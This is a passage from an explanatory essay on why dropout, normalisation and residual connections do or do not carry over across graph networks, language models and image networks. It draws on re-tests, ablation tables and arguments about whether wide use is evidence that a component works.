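The sum covers node v and its neighbours. W is a matrix of learned weights, dᵤ is the number of neighbours of node u plus one, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a node with value 5 has four neighbours with value 0, each of which also has four neighbours. Before the weights are applied, the sum is 5/5 = 1, so most of what distinguished the node is gone after one layer. After many layers, all the nodes can become alike, a problem known as over-smoothing.

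Newer designs called graph Transformers let every node collect information from any other node through attention, and papers had reported that they were clearly better. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, suspected that the older networks had simply been poor baselines. They took three of them (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) and added the three familiar techniques:

new hᵥ = Dropout(σ(Norm(hᵥWᵣ + Σ hᵤW / √(dᵤdᵥ))))

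Norm is either batch or layer normalisation. The term hᵥWᵣ is the residual connection, which carries the node's own features separately into the next layer, multiplied by a learned matrix Wᵣ rather than unchanged. Similar learned shortcuts had worked badly in the 110-layer image network of He and colleagues, but these graph networks have at most ten layers.

Luo and colleagues then tuned the learning rate, width, depth and dropout rate, and chose whether to use normalisation and residual connections in each case. They retrained the graph Transformers with the same search ranges, and also tuned the settings specific to those designs. Each score is the average of five runs. The table gives accuracies for four of the 18 datasets.

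| Dataset | GCN, earlier result | GCN with the new tuning | Best graph Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora (papers linked by citations) | 81.60% | 85.10% | 84.82% |
| Roman-Empire (words in an encyclopedia article) | 73.69% | 91.27% | 92.66% |
| ogbn-arxiv (a larger citation network) | 71.74% | 73.53% | 73.46% |
| pokec (a social network) | 75.45% | 86.33% | 86.10% |

One of the three older networks came first on every dataset except Roman-Empire, 17 of the 18. The tuned GCN alone beat every graph Transformer on 13. On several datasets, "matched" is more accurate than "beat" because the margin is too small to count as a win. On ogbn-arxiv, for example, the lead is 0.07 points, while the standard deviations between runs are 0.12 and 0.22 for the two retrained networks. The more important result is that large published advantages, such as more than 10 points on pokec, disappeared.

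The LSTM likewise overtook newer designs after equal tuning. A few of the graph Transformers had also been undertuned. SGFormer rose from 73.76% to 82.44% on pokec when Luo and colleagues retrained it, but the strongest graph Transformer, Polynormer, hardly changed.

### How much each technique contributed on graphs

Better tuning of width, depth and the learning rate could explain some of the improvement, so Luo and colleagues also removed the techniques one at a time from the tuned networks. These are the results for GCN on five datasets, in percentage points. "Not used" means that the network did better without the technique during tuning.

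| Dataset | Nodes | Without normalisation | Without dropout | Without residual connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | not used | −1.6 | not used |
| Roman-Empire | 22,662 | −0.7 | −6.2 | −16.4 |
| Physics (authors linked by joint papers) | 34,493 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| ogbn-proteins | 132,534 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −4.1 |
| pokec | 1,632,803 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −6.7 |

Removing dropout lowered the average score in all 54 combinations of three networks and 18 datasets. The tuned networks used normalisation in 43 of these combinations and residual connections in 36. Normalisation mattered most on the large graphs, and none of the three networks used it on the three small citation datasets.

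The counts for normalisation and residual connections are more informative than the losses in the table. Luo and colleagues removed these two techniques only where tuning had already found them useful, so the ablation was unlikely to reveal any harm. Cases where the techniques did harm appear in the table as "not used". The losses may also be too large, because the other hyperparameters were chosen with the technique in place. For dropout, the lowest rate in the search was 0.2, so tuning could not switch it off, but the later removal shows that switching it off would not have helped.

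Residual connections had their largest effects on graphs where linked nodes often have different labels, such as Roman-Empire. Mixing a node with its neighbours does the most damage there, which makes a separate route for the node's own information especially useful. The difference between GCN and GraphSAGE supports this explanation. GraphSAGE already multiplies a node's own numbers by one matrix and its neighbours' average by another:

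new hᵥ = σ(hᵥW₁ + average(hᵤ)W₂)

GraphSAGE already has a separate matrix for a node's own features, so adding the residual term hᵥWᵣ does not let the layer compute anything new. On pokec, removing the residual connection lowered GCN's score by 6.7 points and GraphSAGE's by only 0.2. On Roman-Empire, removing it lowered GCN's score by 16.4 points, while the tuned GraphSAGE did not use one at all. Residual connections may therefore help on graphs largely by keeping a node distinct from its neighbours, a problem that image networks do not have in the same form.

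### Tasks about whole graphs

In other tasks, each example is a separate graph, such as a molecule whose solubility the network has to predict. Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, repeated the exercise on 14 datasets, mostly of this kind. On every dataset, at least one of their three improved networks ranked in the top three, and on eight datasets one of them ranked first.

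This comparison is less specific to the three techniques, because the improved networks could also use information about the links, an extra feed-forward layer and a description of each node's position in the graph. GatedGCN, one of the improved networks, had an accuracy of 82.6% on ogbg-ppa, a dataset of protein networks. Its accuracy fell to 68.6% without normalisation and to 9.5% without the information about links. Both components helped on this dataset, but normalisation was far from the only source of the improvement over the older network.

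The ablations again show that residual connections matter most in deep networks. In CLUSTER, an artificial dataset, the network assigns each node to one of six groups, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The improved GCN scored 77.1% with residual connections and 16.5% without them. The other two networks also fell to the level of guessing without them, and all three had more than ten layers. On two datasets of peptides (short chains of amino acids), where three to five layers were enough, GCN did better without residual connections. Kaiming He and colleagues had found the same dependence on depth with photographs, although the benefit appears at a clearly different depth on graphs.

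Dropout also helped on most of these datasets, but at much lower rates. The best rate was 0.2 or lower in 97% of cases and 0.1 or lower in 64%. The search in the 2024 study included no rate below 0.2, and the original dropout papers usually switched off half of the units inside the network. Someone who tried dropout on molecules at the original rate could easily have concluded that it does not transfer.

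### Several labels at once

The 2024 and 2025 studies have the same three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. *Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification* (Xiao and Zhang, 2026) tested similar improvements on a task where each node can have several labels, such as a protein with several functions. It followed the general approach of the 2024 study but used different datasets and mostly different networks. The paper is still a draft, with a few results missing.

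On four of the five datasets, at least one of the tuned older networks beat CorGCN, a recent method designed for multiple labels, on most measures. CorGCN stayed ahead on the fifth, PCG. As in the earlier studies, much of a specialised method's apparent advantage had come from weak baselines.

The ablations are less favourable to the three techniques. The table gives GCN's macro average precision, where higher is better and the maximum is 100.

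| Dataset | All three techniques | Without dropout | Without residual connections | Without normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humloc | 31.1 | 24.9 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
| BlogCatalog | 9.9 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| PCG | 24.1 | 21.6 | 25.1 | 24.7 |
| PPI | 73.5 | 82.3 | 66.1 | 64.5 |
| Delve | 84.2 | 82.7 | missing | 85.7 |

All three techniques helped on Humloc. They also helped on average on BlogCatalog, but the full network's scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs, so the smaller differences there are unreliable. On PCG the network did slightly better without residual connections, and on Delve, a graph with more than a million nodes, it did better without normalisation. The Delve result differs from those in the 2024 study, where normalisation helped on every large graph.

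The other two networks responded in opposite ways on Delve. Removing residual connections lowered SSGConv's score from 84.4 to 54.5 but raised GCNII's from 85.4 to 86.1. GCNII already feeds the original input into every layer, so an additional shortcut may be redundant, as it seems to be in GraphSAGE. Redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SSGConv also mixes in the original input and still did much worse without the shortcut.

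The clearest exception is dropout on PPI, a network of interacting proteins. Xiao and Zhang write that dropout consistently improves generalisation, but removing it there raised GCN's score by almost 9 points and the other two networks' scores by about 12 or 13. The standard deviations are below 1 point, so chance is not a plausible cause. Their search was supposed to include a dropout rate of zero, so a complete search should have switched dropout off on this dataset. The tuned networks had already beaten CorGCN on PPI even though dropout was lowering their scores.

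## Where the three techniques stop helping, and why they carry over

Dropout helped on most graph datasets but clearly hurt performance on one protein-interaction network. Researchers understand such mixed results better in language modelling, where dropout's effect depends largely on how often training repeats the same text.

### Dropout and repeated text

A large language model is typically trained on each piece of text about once. Each batch is therefore new to it, and the loss on that batch, measured before the update, is almost the same as the loss on a test set. Dropout has little overfitting to prevent, but it still hinders training, because every update trains a network with some of its units missing.

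Developers have gradually lowered the dropout rate, the share of units switched off during training. It was one half in 2012 and a tenth in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and Meta reports no dropout for its Llama models. Until recently, nobody had tested this trend thoroughly. For *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word, with and without dropout. The models trained without it had a lower loss, were better at recognising grammatical sentences and answering questions, and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

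The harm grew with the dropout rate. A 2023 paper had reported that dropout helps when used only early in training, but when Liu and colleagues switched it off after the first 35% of training, the models still did worse than those that never had it. The researchers used published hyperparameters without retuning them for each dropout rate, so better tuning might have reduced the harm.

LSTMs provide similar evidence. Dropout greatly helped the LSTMs that Melis and colleagues trained on Penn Treebank, a small dataset that networks train on many times over. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs on a large amount of web text, with minimal overfitting, and found that removing dropout clearly lowered the loss. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the amount of repetition most plausibly explains the opposite results.

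*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tests repetition more directly, using a method related to dropout. The method randomly varies how the program splits words into tokens, rather than dropping units. For example, "unhappy" might be split into "un" and "happy" on one pass and "unh" and "appy" on the next. The experiment used models with 45 million weights and measured the loss in bits per byte of text.

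| Passes through the text | Change in loss from random cutting |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.021 (worse) |
| 4 | +0.010 (worse) |
| 8 | −0.022 (better) |
| 16 | −0.154 (better) |

The same method at the same strength changes from harmful to helpful somewhere between four and eight passes. A researcher who tested only one number of passes would have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

### Regularisation returns

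Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so some developers may have to repeat their data. Regularisation, the set of methods that reduce overfitting, then becomes useful again. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. Without dropout, its loss on new text began to rise after about 28 passes. A dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers raised its average score on six tasks from 46.8% to 51.3%. Nearly half of that gain came from LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word. The original dropout rate of 0.5 was too high.

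Weight decay is now an alternative to dropout. In the same experiment, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the average to 50.0%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that when text is limited but computation is not, the best weight decay is 30 times the standard value.

A weak baseline can therefore easily distort comparisons on repeated text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a claim that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, cope better with repetition than standard models. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million weights had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for a standard model. With much stronger weight decay, the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the standard model's small lead under stronger weight decay means little. But most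 of the diffusion model's original advantage had come from regularising the standard model too weakly.

Randomly hiding some of the input still helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to standard models that already had strong weight decay. The loss fell with all five seeds at every model size, by an average of about 0.006 at 72 million weights and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, although each training step processes the text twice.

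*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from a similar idea. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered a small model's best loss from 4.015 to 3.841. But the experiment used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual value, so the random tokens may partly have made up for the low weight decay.

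Too little data can also make dropout useless. In their original experiments with handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout raised the error when the training set was very small. *Regularization Effect of Dropout* (Zhao, 2021) reproduced this pattern with ten runs at each dataset size. Dropout helped only in a middle range of sizes, and that range differed between tasks. The failure on very small datasets is surprising because overfitting should be worst there. The idea that dropout reduces overfitting explains well why it disappeared from large language models, but does not fully predict when dropout will help.

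### Dropping whole layers

Some forms of dropout may return for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Layer dropout skips whole blocks of a Transformer at random, which saves the computation those blocks would have needed:

y = x + (M/ρ) × F(x)

M is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. The block can be skipped because the residual connection still passes x on when the block contributes nothing.

*Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,400 training experiments with this method. In early tests, skipping each block 10% of the time raised the loss on new text by about 3%. Results improved when later blocks were skipped more often than earlier ones and skipping decreased as training went on. These changes saved up to 25% of the training computation with similar or lower loss. Leaving out layers after training, which can make a model faster to use, also harmed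 these models less.

Weight decay has had a similar history. It began as a way to reduce overfitting, but Elhoushi and colleagues cite evidence that in large language models it mainly affects how training proceeds.

### Why batch normalisation gave way to other normalisers

Batch normalisation depends on each batch being a good sample of the data. If a batch contains one example, the mean equals that example's activation and the normalised value is always zero. With two examples, the normalised values are practically always −1 and +1, so activations of 3 and 5 give the same result as 3 and 500. Image networks are somewhat less affected because they also average over all the positions in each picture. Even so, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier papers showing that some normalisation methods are highly sensitive to batch size and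 can make training unstable.

Batch normalisation has further problems with text. Suppose a batch contains 32 texts and only two are longer than 900 words. If the program normalises each position separately, the statistics for word 901 come from two examples. If it averages over all positions, every word's activations depend partly on later words, which a language model is supposed to predict and which do not exist yet when it writes new text.

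Layer normalisation avoids these problems because it uses only the activations for a single token. RMS norm simplifies it further by leaving out the subtraction of the mean:

yᵢ = γᵢ × xᵢ / √(average of x² + ε)

For activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average square is 30 and its square root is about 5.48. With γ = 1, RMS norm gives 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46, whereas layer normalisation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Both control the size of the activations, but only layer normalisation centres them on zero. Since RMS norm works well in language models, centring is apparently not essential there.

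### The failed explanation of batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable while the earlier layers changed. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and adding random noise to the normalised activations. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, which made the next layer's inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation.

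The noisy network did almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalised one, and both did much better than the network without normalisation. If stability were the source of the benefit, the noise should have removed it. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested a definition of instability more relevant to training. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. If batch normalisation reduced the disturbance from earlier layers, the two gradients should have been more alike with it than without it. Instead, they differed about as much, and sometimes more.

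These experiments are strong evidence against the original explanation, at least for the networks tested. The evidence for its replacement is less direct. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. A gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, so a large step is risky if the slope changes quickly. When they moved the weights along the gradient, the gradient changed far less in the normalised network, sometimes by a factor of almost 100. This would explain why batch normalisation allows higher learning rates.

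Several other ways of rescaling the activations made the loss smoother and sped up training about as much as batch normalisation. This fits the theory that a smoother loss speeds up training, but smoothness could also be a side effect of whatever makes training faster. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a different explanation, that normalisation lets training adjust the length and direction of each unit's weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another, that batch normalisation makes most blocks of a residual network contribute little at first, so training starts on what is effectively a shallower network. Several of these explanations could be partly right.

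### Transformers without normalisation

Researchers had trained deep image networks without normalisation before 2025, but they usually needed special starting weights or other changes to the training setup. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a simpler substitute. (This is Jiachen Zhu, not the Zhu of the hyper-connections paper.) They plotted the inputs of layer normalisation against its outputs in trained networks. About 99% of the points lay near a straight line, while the normaliser squashed the few extreme values, which gave the plot an S shape.

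Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh, has that shape built in:

y = γ × tanh(αx) + β

Tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, and the network learns α, γ and β. With α = 0.5, inputs of 0.2, 2 and 50 become 0.10, 0.76 and 1.00 before the final scaling. The program does not have to compute any averages.

| Network and measure | With normalisation | With Dynamic Tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision Transformer, base size, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
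| Vision Transformer, large size, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| Caduceus, classifying DNA | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights, average of 15 tasks | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights, average of 15 tasks | 54.9% | 54.9% |

The 0.2-point gain for the smaller image network could easily be chance. The close match in language models is more convincing because it holds at four sizes, but it required some tuning. The best starting value of α fell as the networks got wider and differed between attention layers and the other layers. Zhu and colleagues also added a learned scale near the input, whereas the models with RMS norm kept the original recipe.

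Dynamic Tanh still does part of what a normaliser does. As the activations became more spread out during training, α shrank roughly in proportion. The squashing by tanh is also necessary. When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh but kept α, an image network reached 61% accuracy and then failed. In preliminary tests, Dynamic Tanh worked poorly as a direct replacement for batch normalisation in residual image networks, so this substitution also depends on the setting.

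Chen, Lu and colleagues then studied which shapes of function would work. Training failed if they shifted the curve too far from zero, made it flat over a wide range around zero, or let it grow too quickly. A curve that sloped downwards worked almost as well as one that sloped upwards. After a large search they chose Derf, which uses the error function, another S-shaped curve:

y = γ × erf(αx + s) + β

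The base Vision Transformer reached 82.8% accuracy with Derf and 82.5% with Dynamic Tanh. Picking the best of many candidates tends to exaggerate a gain, so results on tasks outside the search are more informative. On DNA, Derf scored 87.3%, while layer normalisation and Dynamic Tanh both scored 86.9%. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a related function that handles extreme values more like layer normalisation does.

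### Changing the residual connection

Nearly all large language models still have residual connections, which add the outputs of all earlier blocks to the original input, each with a fixed weight of 1. After 100 outputs of about equal size, each new one is a small part of the total. Zhu and colleagues found that activations tend to become more spread out in deeper layers. Several recent designs try to make the sum more flexible.

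Hyper-connections replace the single running sum with several parallel ones, called streams. With n streams h₁ to hₙ, a simplified version is:

new hᵢ = Σ Mᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ × F(Σ aⱼhⱼ)

The weights a determine how much of each stream the layer reads, b determines how much of its output goes back to each stream, and M mixes the streams. With one stream and all the weights equal to 1, this is an ordinary residual connection. Learned mixing provided most of the gain originally reported.

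That mixing can weaken the guarantee that made residual connections useful. If M enlarges a signal by 10% at every layer, the signal grows about 300-fold over 60 layers. In late 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a version in which every entry of M is zero or more and every row and column adds up to 1. Suppose M has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and two streams hold the values 3 and 1. After mixing, they hold 2.8 and 1.2, which still add up to 4. Mixing alone cannot make the values grow without limit, however many times the network repeats it.

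Attention residuals, from Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, replace the fixed weights of 1 with learned weights that add up to 1:

x_L = w₀x₀ + w₁F₁ + … + w_(L−1)F_(L−1)

Here x₀ is the original input, and F₁ to F_(L−1) are the outputs of the earlier blocks. Each layer can take more from one earlier layer and less from another, depending on the text. Moonshot's tests were favourable, but independent re-tests of both methods gave mixed results.

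These designs keep a short route from early layers to late ones, but change how much information travels along it and which layers that information comes from. If they replace the ordinary residual connection, the formula y = x + F(x) will fall out of use, but networks will still have the short route.

### Techniques, principles and explanations

A technique can disappear while its underlying principle remains useful, and both can outlast the original explanation.

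| Original technique | Current use | Principle behind it | Original explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | Mostly absent from large language models trained once through their data, useful when data repeat | Random noise can reduce overfitting | Partly supported: units should not rely on particular other units |
| Batch normalisation | Common in image and graph networks, replaced in language models | Keep activations within a workable range | Contradicted: stable inputs to each layer |
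| Residual connections | Nearly universal in large models, with variants appearing | Give information and gradients a short path through the network | Partly supported: blocks can easily pass their input on unchanged |

The evidence that dropout makes units less dependent on one another is indirect. Liu and colleagues suggested that if it does, a model might store several copies of the same fact, which would make the fact harder to change. One method for editing facts did work better on models trained without dropout, but another worked equally well on models trained with and without it. Neither test directly measured how much the units depended on one another.

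How broadly a technique is defined affects whether it counts as a lasting success. Batch normalisation succeeded in language modelling if the term covers every normaliser, but failed there if it covers only the 2015 formula. Both descriptions are defensible, but only the principle of normalisation carried over to language models.

### Why some methods carry over

The best-supported explanation for why these techniques carry over is that they address difficulties many networks share. Residual connections help more as networks get deeper, and randomly cutting words begins to help after several passes through the text. Language models have kept residual connections and mostly abandoned dropout, as one would expect if depth still causes them difficulty but they rarely overfit. But researchers often identify the shared difficulty only after a method has succeeded. A fair test would be to name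 the difficulty beforehand and predict where the method will help.

A large effect makes a method easier to recognise. The gain from residual connections in the 34-layer network was too large to be chance, so one run was enough to show it. But a large gain in one setting may not carry over to another. Random rewards improved Qwen models substantially but did not help some other models. A method can also spread widely without a large effect, as RMS norm did, although Gundlach and colleagues measured only a small gain over layer normalisation.

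There is some evidence that a method carries over more easily if it tolerates different hyperparameters, since other groups will try it with their own recipes. Batch normalisation works with a wider range of learning rates, which should make it easier to adopt. Zhu and colleagues compared their own method, Dynamic Tanh, with Fixup and SkipInit, two older methods that avoid normalisation by changing how the network is initialised. Both older methods needed much lower learning rates to train. Even after a learning-rate search, they reached only 77.2% and 74.1% accuracy on the base Vision Transformer, compared with 82.3% for layer normalisation. Because Zhu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, the older methods might do better with more work.

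Tolerance can also depend on a small detail of the code. Elhoushi and colleagues found that dividing by ρ in layer dropout kept the best learning rate, weight decay and batch size about the same at most dropout rates. Without that division, which several published versions of the method leave out, researchers would have to retune for each rate.

A durable method also has to work alongside other components. Residual connections and normalisation are in nearly every Transformer, and layer dropout depends on the residual connection. Two methods that each help alone can help much less together. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' study of random tokens, training the model to predict words further ahead lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.870. Combining this with 15% random tokens, which also helped alone, gave 3.995, hardly better than using neither. But nobody has shown that lasting methods combine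 unusually well. Later researchers designed their networks around residual connections and normalisation, so some of their compatibility may be a result of their success.

Simplicity may help a technique carry over, but this is mostly conjecture. Adding x takes one line of code, and it worked better than the learned gates of highway networks in the 110-layer test. RMS norm is simpler than layer normalisation. Simple methods also take less work to try and are harder to get wrong, so people discover their uses sooner. But batch normalisation became standard in image networks even though its different behaviour in training and in use makes it awkward to program. Companies have also adopted attention residuals and hyper-connections, which are much more complicated than addition.

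All five reasons come mainly from looking at methods that succeeded. Many forgotten methods may also have been simple or addressed a common difficulty. To find out which properties matter, researchers could rate a large set of new methods on each property before anyone re-tests them, then see which ratings predict the gains. Narang and colleagues re-tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer, about the right kind of sample, but did not rate them beforehand.

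## What wide and lasting use does and does not show

The argument from durability depends on successful tests of a method, not on its number of users, though users are easy to count. A test compares networks with and without the method, so training one network that includes it is not a test.

### Why use might count as testing

The best reason to treat use as a kind of testing is that users have strong incentives to drop what doesn't work. Developers of language models compete with one another, use different data and gain nothing by protecting the reputation of someone else's paper. They also pay for every hour of computation. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and one component slows it by 5%. A company that found the component useless would save nearly $500,000 by removing it, and could test it on smaller models for $10,000 a run. Removing a component often takes one line of code.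 If rival companies all keep paying for it, they probably benefit from it.

Developers have dropped many components. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of the activations. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), the inventors of RMS norm reported that this step added little to quality but took noticeable computation. Most language models with downloadable weights released after 2023 omit it. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds today's models structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019, although developers have since replaced its position encoding, form of attention and activation function. They have kept its residual connections throughout these changes.

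Developers are now changing residual connections too. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue with entries up to 23 November 2026, lists hyper-connections in Tencent's Hy4, ERNIE 5.5 Flash and a GLM model, and learned residual gates in a model from Meta. All four models have hundreds of billions of weights. Companies willing to change such a basic part of such expensive models would presumably also remove a part they knew to be useless.

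Companies have much less reason to investigate components that cost almost nothing than expensive ones. If a component slows training by 0.1%, removing it from a $10 million run saves $10,000, which is the price of one small test, and removing it might make the run fail. A sensible company leaves the component in, so cheap components can last for years without anyone checking whether they help.

### What happens when people do check

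Nobody seems to have counted how often users remove a standard component and compare the results. Individual papers show very different habits.

*ViT-5* (2026) retests several language-model components in Vision Transformers. Replacing layer normalisation with RMS norm raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points in the base-sized network, a gain so small that it could be chance if it comes from single runs. SwiGLU clearly reduced performance when combined with LayerScale, which starts each layer's contribution near zero.

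*Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) reports only a limited gain from using SwiGLU in an image network. The researchers kept it anyway to stay in line with other modern designs, and they needed QK-Norm to keep training stable with it. A count of SwiGLU's users would include this network as a success despite the limited gain.

Other papers rely on earlier work. *Instella* (2025), which describes language models with 3 billion weights, justifies RMS norm, QK-Norm and SwiGLU by citing the results of previous models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares optimisers on "Llama-style" networks of three sizes, all with RMS norm, rotary position encoding and SwiGLU. Keeping the network fixed is good practice when comparing optimisers, but an experiment can't measure the effect of a component that every version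 contains.

Wide and lasting use tests whether a component works with new data, new sizes and new training methods. It would reveal the problem with a method like HybridNorm, which made training fail at 3 billion weights, but it would not reveal that a component does nothing. Companies may also run removal tests that they never publish, so components have probably been tested more than the literature shows, but outsiders can't tell which ones or with what results.

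### A thousand copies of one recipe

Users often copy a whole set of components together. PulseAugur's *Transformer LLM Architectures Converge on Standard Stack* summarises an analysis of 53 language models from 2017 to 2025, which found convergence on a standard set. It includes RMS norm before each layer, rotary position encoding, SwiGLU and a form of attention that shares stored numbers to save memory. The analysis attributes the convergence partly to better training and partly to practical matters, such as which components already have fast code.

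Designs were more varied before Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla combined RMS norm with an ungated feed-forward layer, while Google's PaLM combined SwiGLU with layer normalisation. Llama combined RMS norm, rotary encoding and SwiGLU in a model that other researchers could study and build on, and most later open models followed its design.

Copying is also common in newer models. Of the 29 models in Raschka's catalogue dated between September and November 2026, at least nine reuse or extend the design of a named earlier model. Raschka describes three of the 29 as using attention residuals, but two of those are based on Kimi K3, one as a further-trained version and the other as a different company's derivative, so the three models reflect at most two separate decisions to use them.

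Statisticians have a formula for how much such dependence matters. If every pair among n results has the same correlation ρ, the average of the results is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand results are worth about 10 independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.1, and only 2 if it is 0.5. Even these figures overstate the evidence for a copied component, because they are calculated as if every use were a test.

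The best reply is that teams also chose what to copy. They could have copied PaLM or Chinchilla instead, and some would have stopped using a recipe that failed on their data. The recipe's wide use is therefore good evidence for it as a whole, but much weaker evidence for any one part.

### How gated activations became standard

SwiGLU is a useful example because one feature of the layer had experimental support when people began to copy it, and another did not. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by one matrix, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. SwiGLU uses three matrices:

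output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol ⊗ means that the layer multiplies matching entries of the two lists, so one list acts as a gate on the other. If an entry of xV is 3 and the matching entry of xW is 2, the product is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If the entry of xW is −2 instead, the product is −0.24 × 3 = −0.72.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several gated layers in a Transformer based on T5. These layers have a third weight matrix, so he cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep each layer at about 4.7 million weights. He also did four short training runs of each design to measure how much the results varied between runs.

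| Feed-forward layer | Loss in short runs (standard deviation) | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU (negative values become zero) | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 | 72.76 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 | 72.40 |
| GLU, the original gated layer | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear (a product with no Swish or similar function) | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 | 73.81 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 | 73.96 |
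| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 | 74.56 |

Swish alone hardly changed the loss, and the bilinear layer did well without Swish, so most of the gain came from multiplying the two lists. The improvement in loss was several times the noise. Shazeer offered no theory to explain it.

The re-tests by Narang and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues also found a gain, although the first used the same T5 code and Shazeer was a co-author of the paper. Some controlled evidence therefore supports the gate's popularity in language models, but the evidence from image networks is much less favourable.

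A partial explanation came six years after Shazeer's paper. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analysed very wide networks with two layers. In that simplified setting, the training loss after t steps is at most:

(1 − 1/κ)^t × starting loss

The condition number κ measures how unevenly training proceeds. When κ is high, training corrects some kinds of error much more slowly than others. If κ is 100, the bound on the loss after 100 steps is 37% of the starting loss. If κ is 10, it is below 0.01%. For n random training examples with d input numbers each, Lyu and colleagues found that κ grows in proportion to n/d without the gate but only n/d² with it. Their experiments with GPT-2 and Vision Transformers also suggested that gating speeds up training without much changing the gap between training loss and test loss. Real language models are far from the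 theory's assumptions, so this explanation is plausible but not settled.

Shazeer's choice of width spread along with the gate. His network's main width was 768, and he used 2,048 hidden units, a ratio of 8/3, to make the comparison fair. His experiments did not test whether that ratio was the best one. Many later models copied it anyway, so someone who judged only by popularity would have trusted the ratio as much as the gate. Some recent models use other ratios, such as 3 in the study of orthogonality constraints and 3.8 in Domyn Edge, a small language model in Raschka's gallery.

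### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

Early choices can also become hard to reverse, which economists call path dependence. Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard its standard example in 1985, and W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how it can arise when a technology becomes more attractive with each new user. Suppose method A is worth 10 to a new user and method B is worth 12, and each earlier user of a method adds 1 by improving the shared code. If the first three people happen to pick A, A is worth 13 to the fourth, so that person and everyone afterwards picks A too, even though B would be better with the same number of users.

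Other economists have disputed that QWERTY was much worse than its rivals, and lock-in has limits in deep learning too. A new method can still replace an established one if its advantage outweighs the effort of switching, as happened when SwiGLU and RMS norm displaced older components. Long survival is therefore some evidence that no known alternative is much better, but a slightly better one may exist. Lock-in is also less of a barrier to removing a component than to replacing it, because removal requires no new fast code, though the rest of the recipe may still need retuning.

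Computer chips can favour some methods in a similar way. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She warns that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests, for example, that chips designed for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect diffusion models for text, even if those would eventually work better. It also acknowledges that hardware has the benefit of concentrating effort on ideas that people can use immediately.

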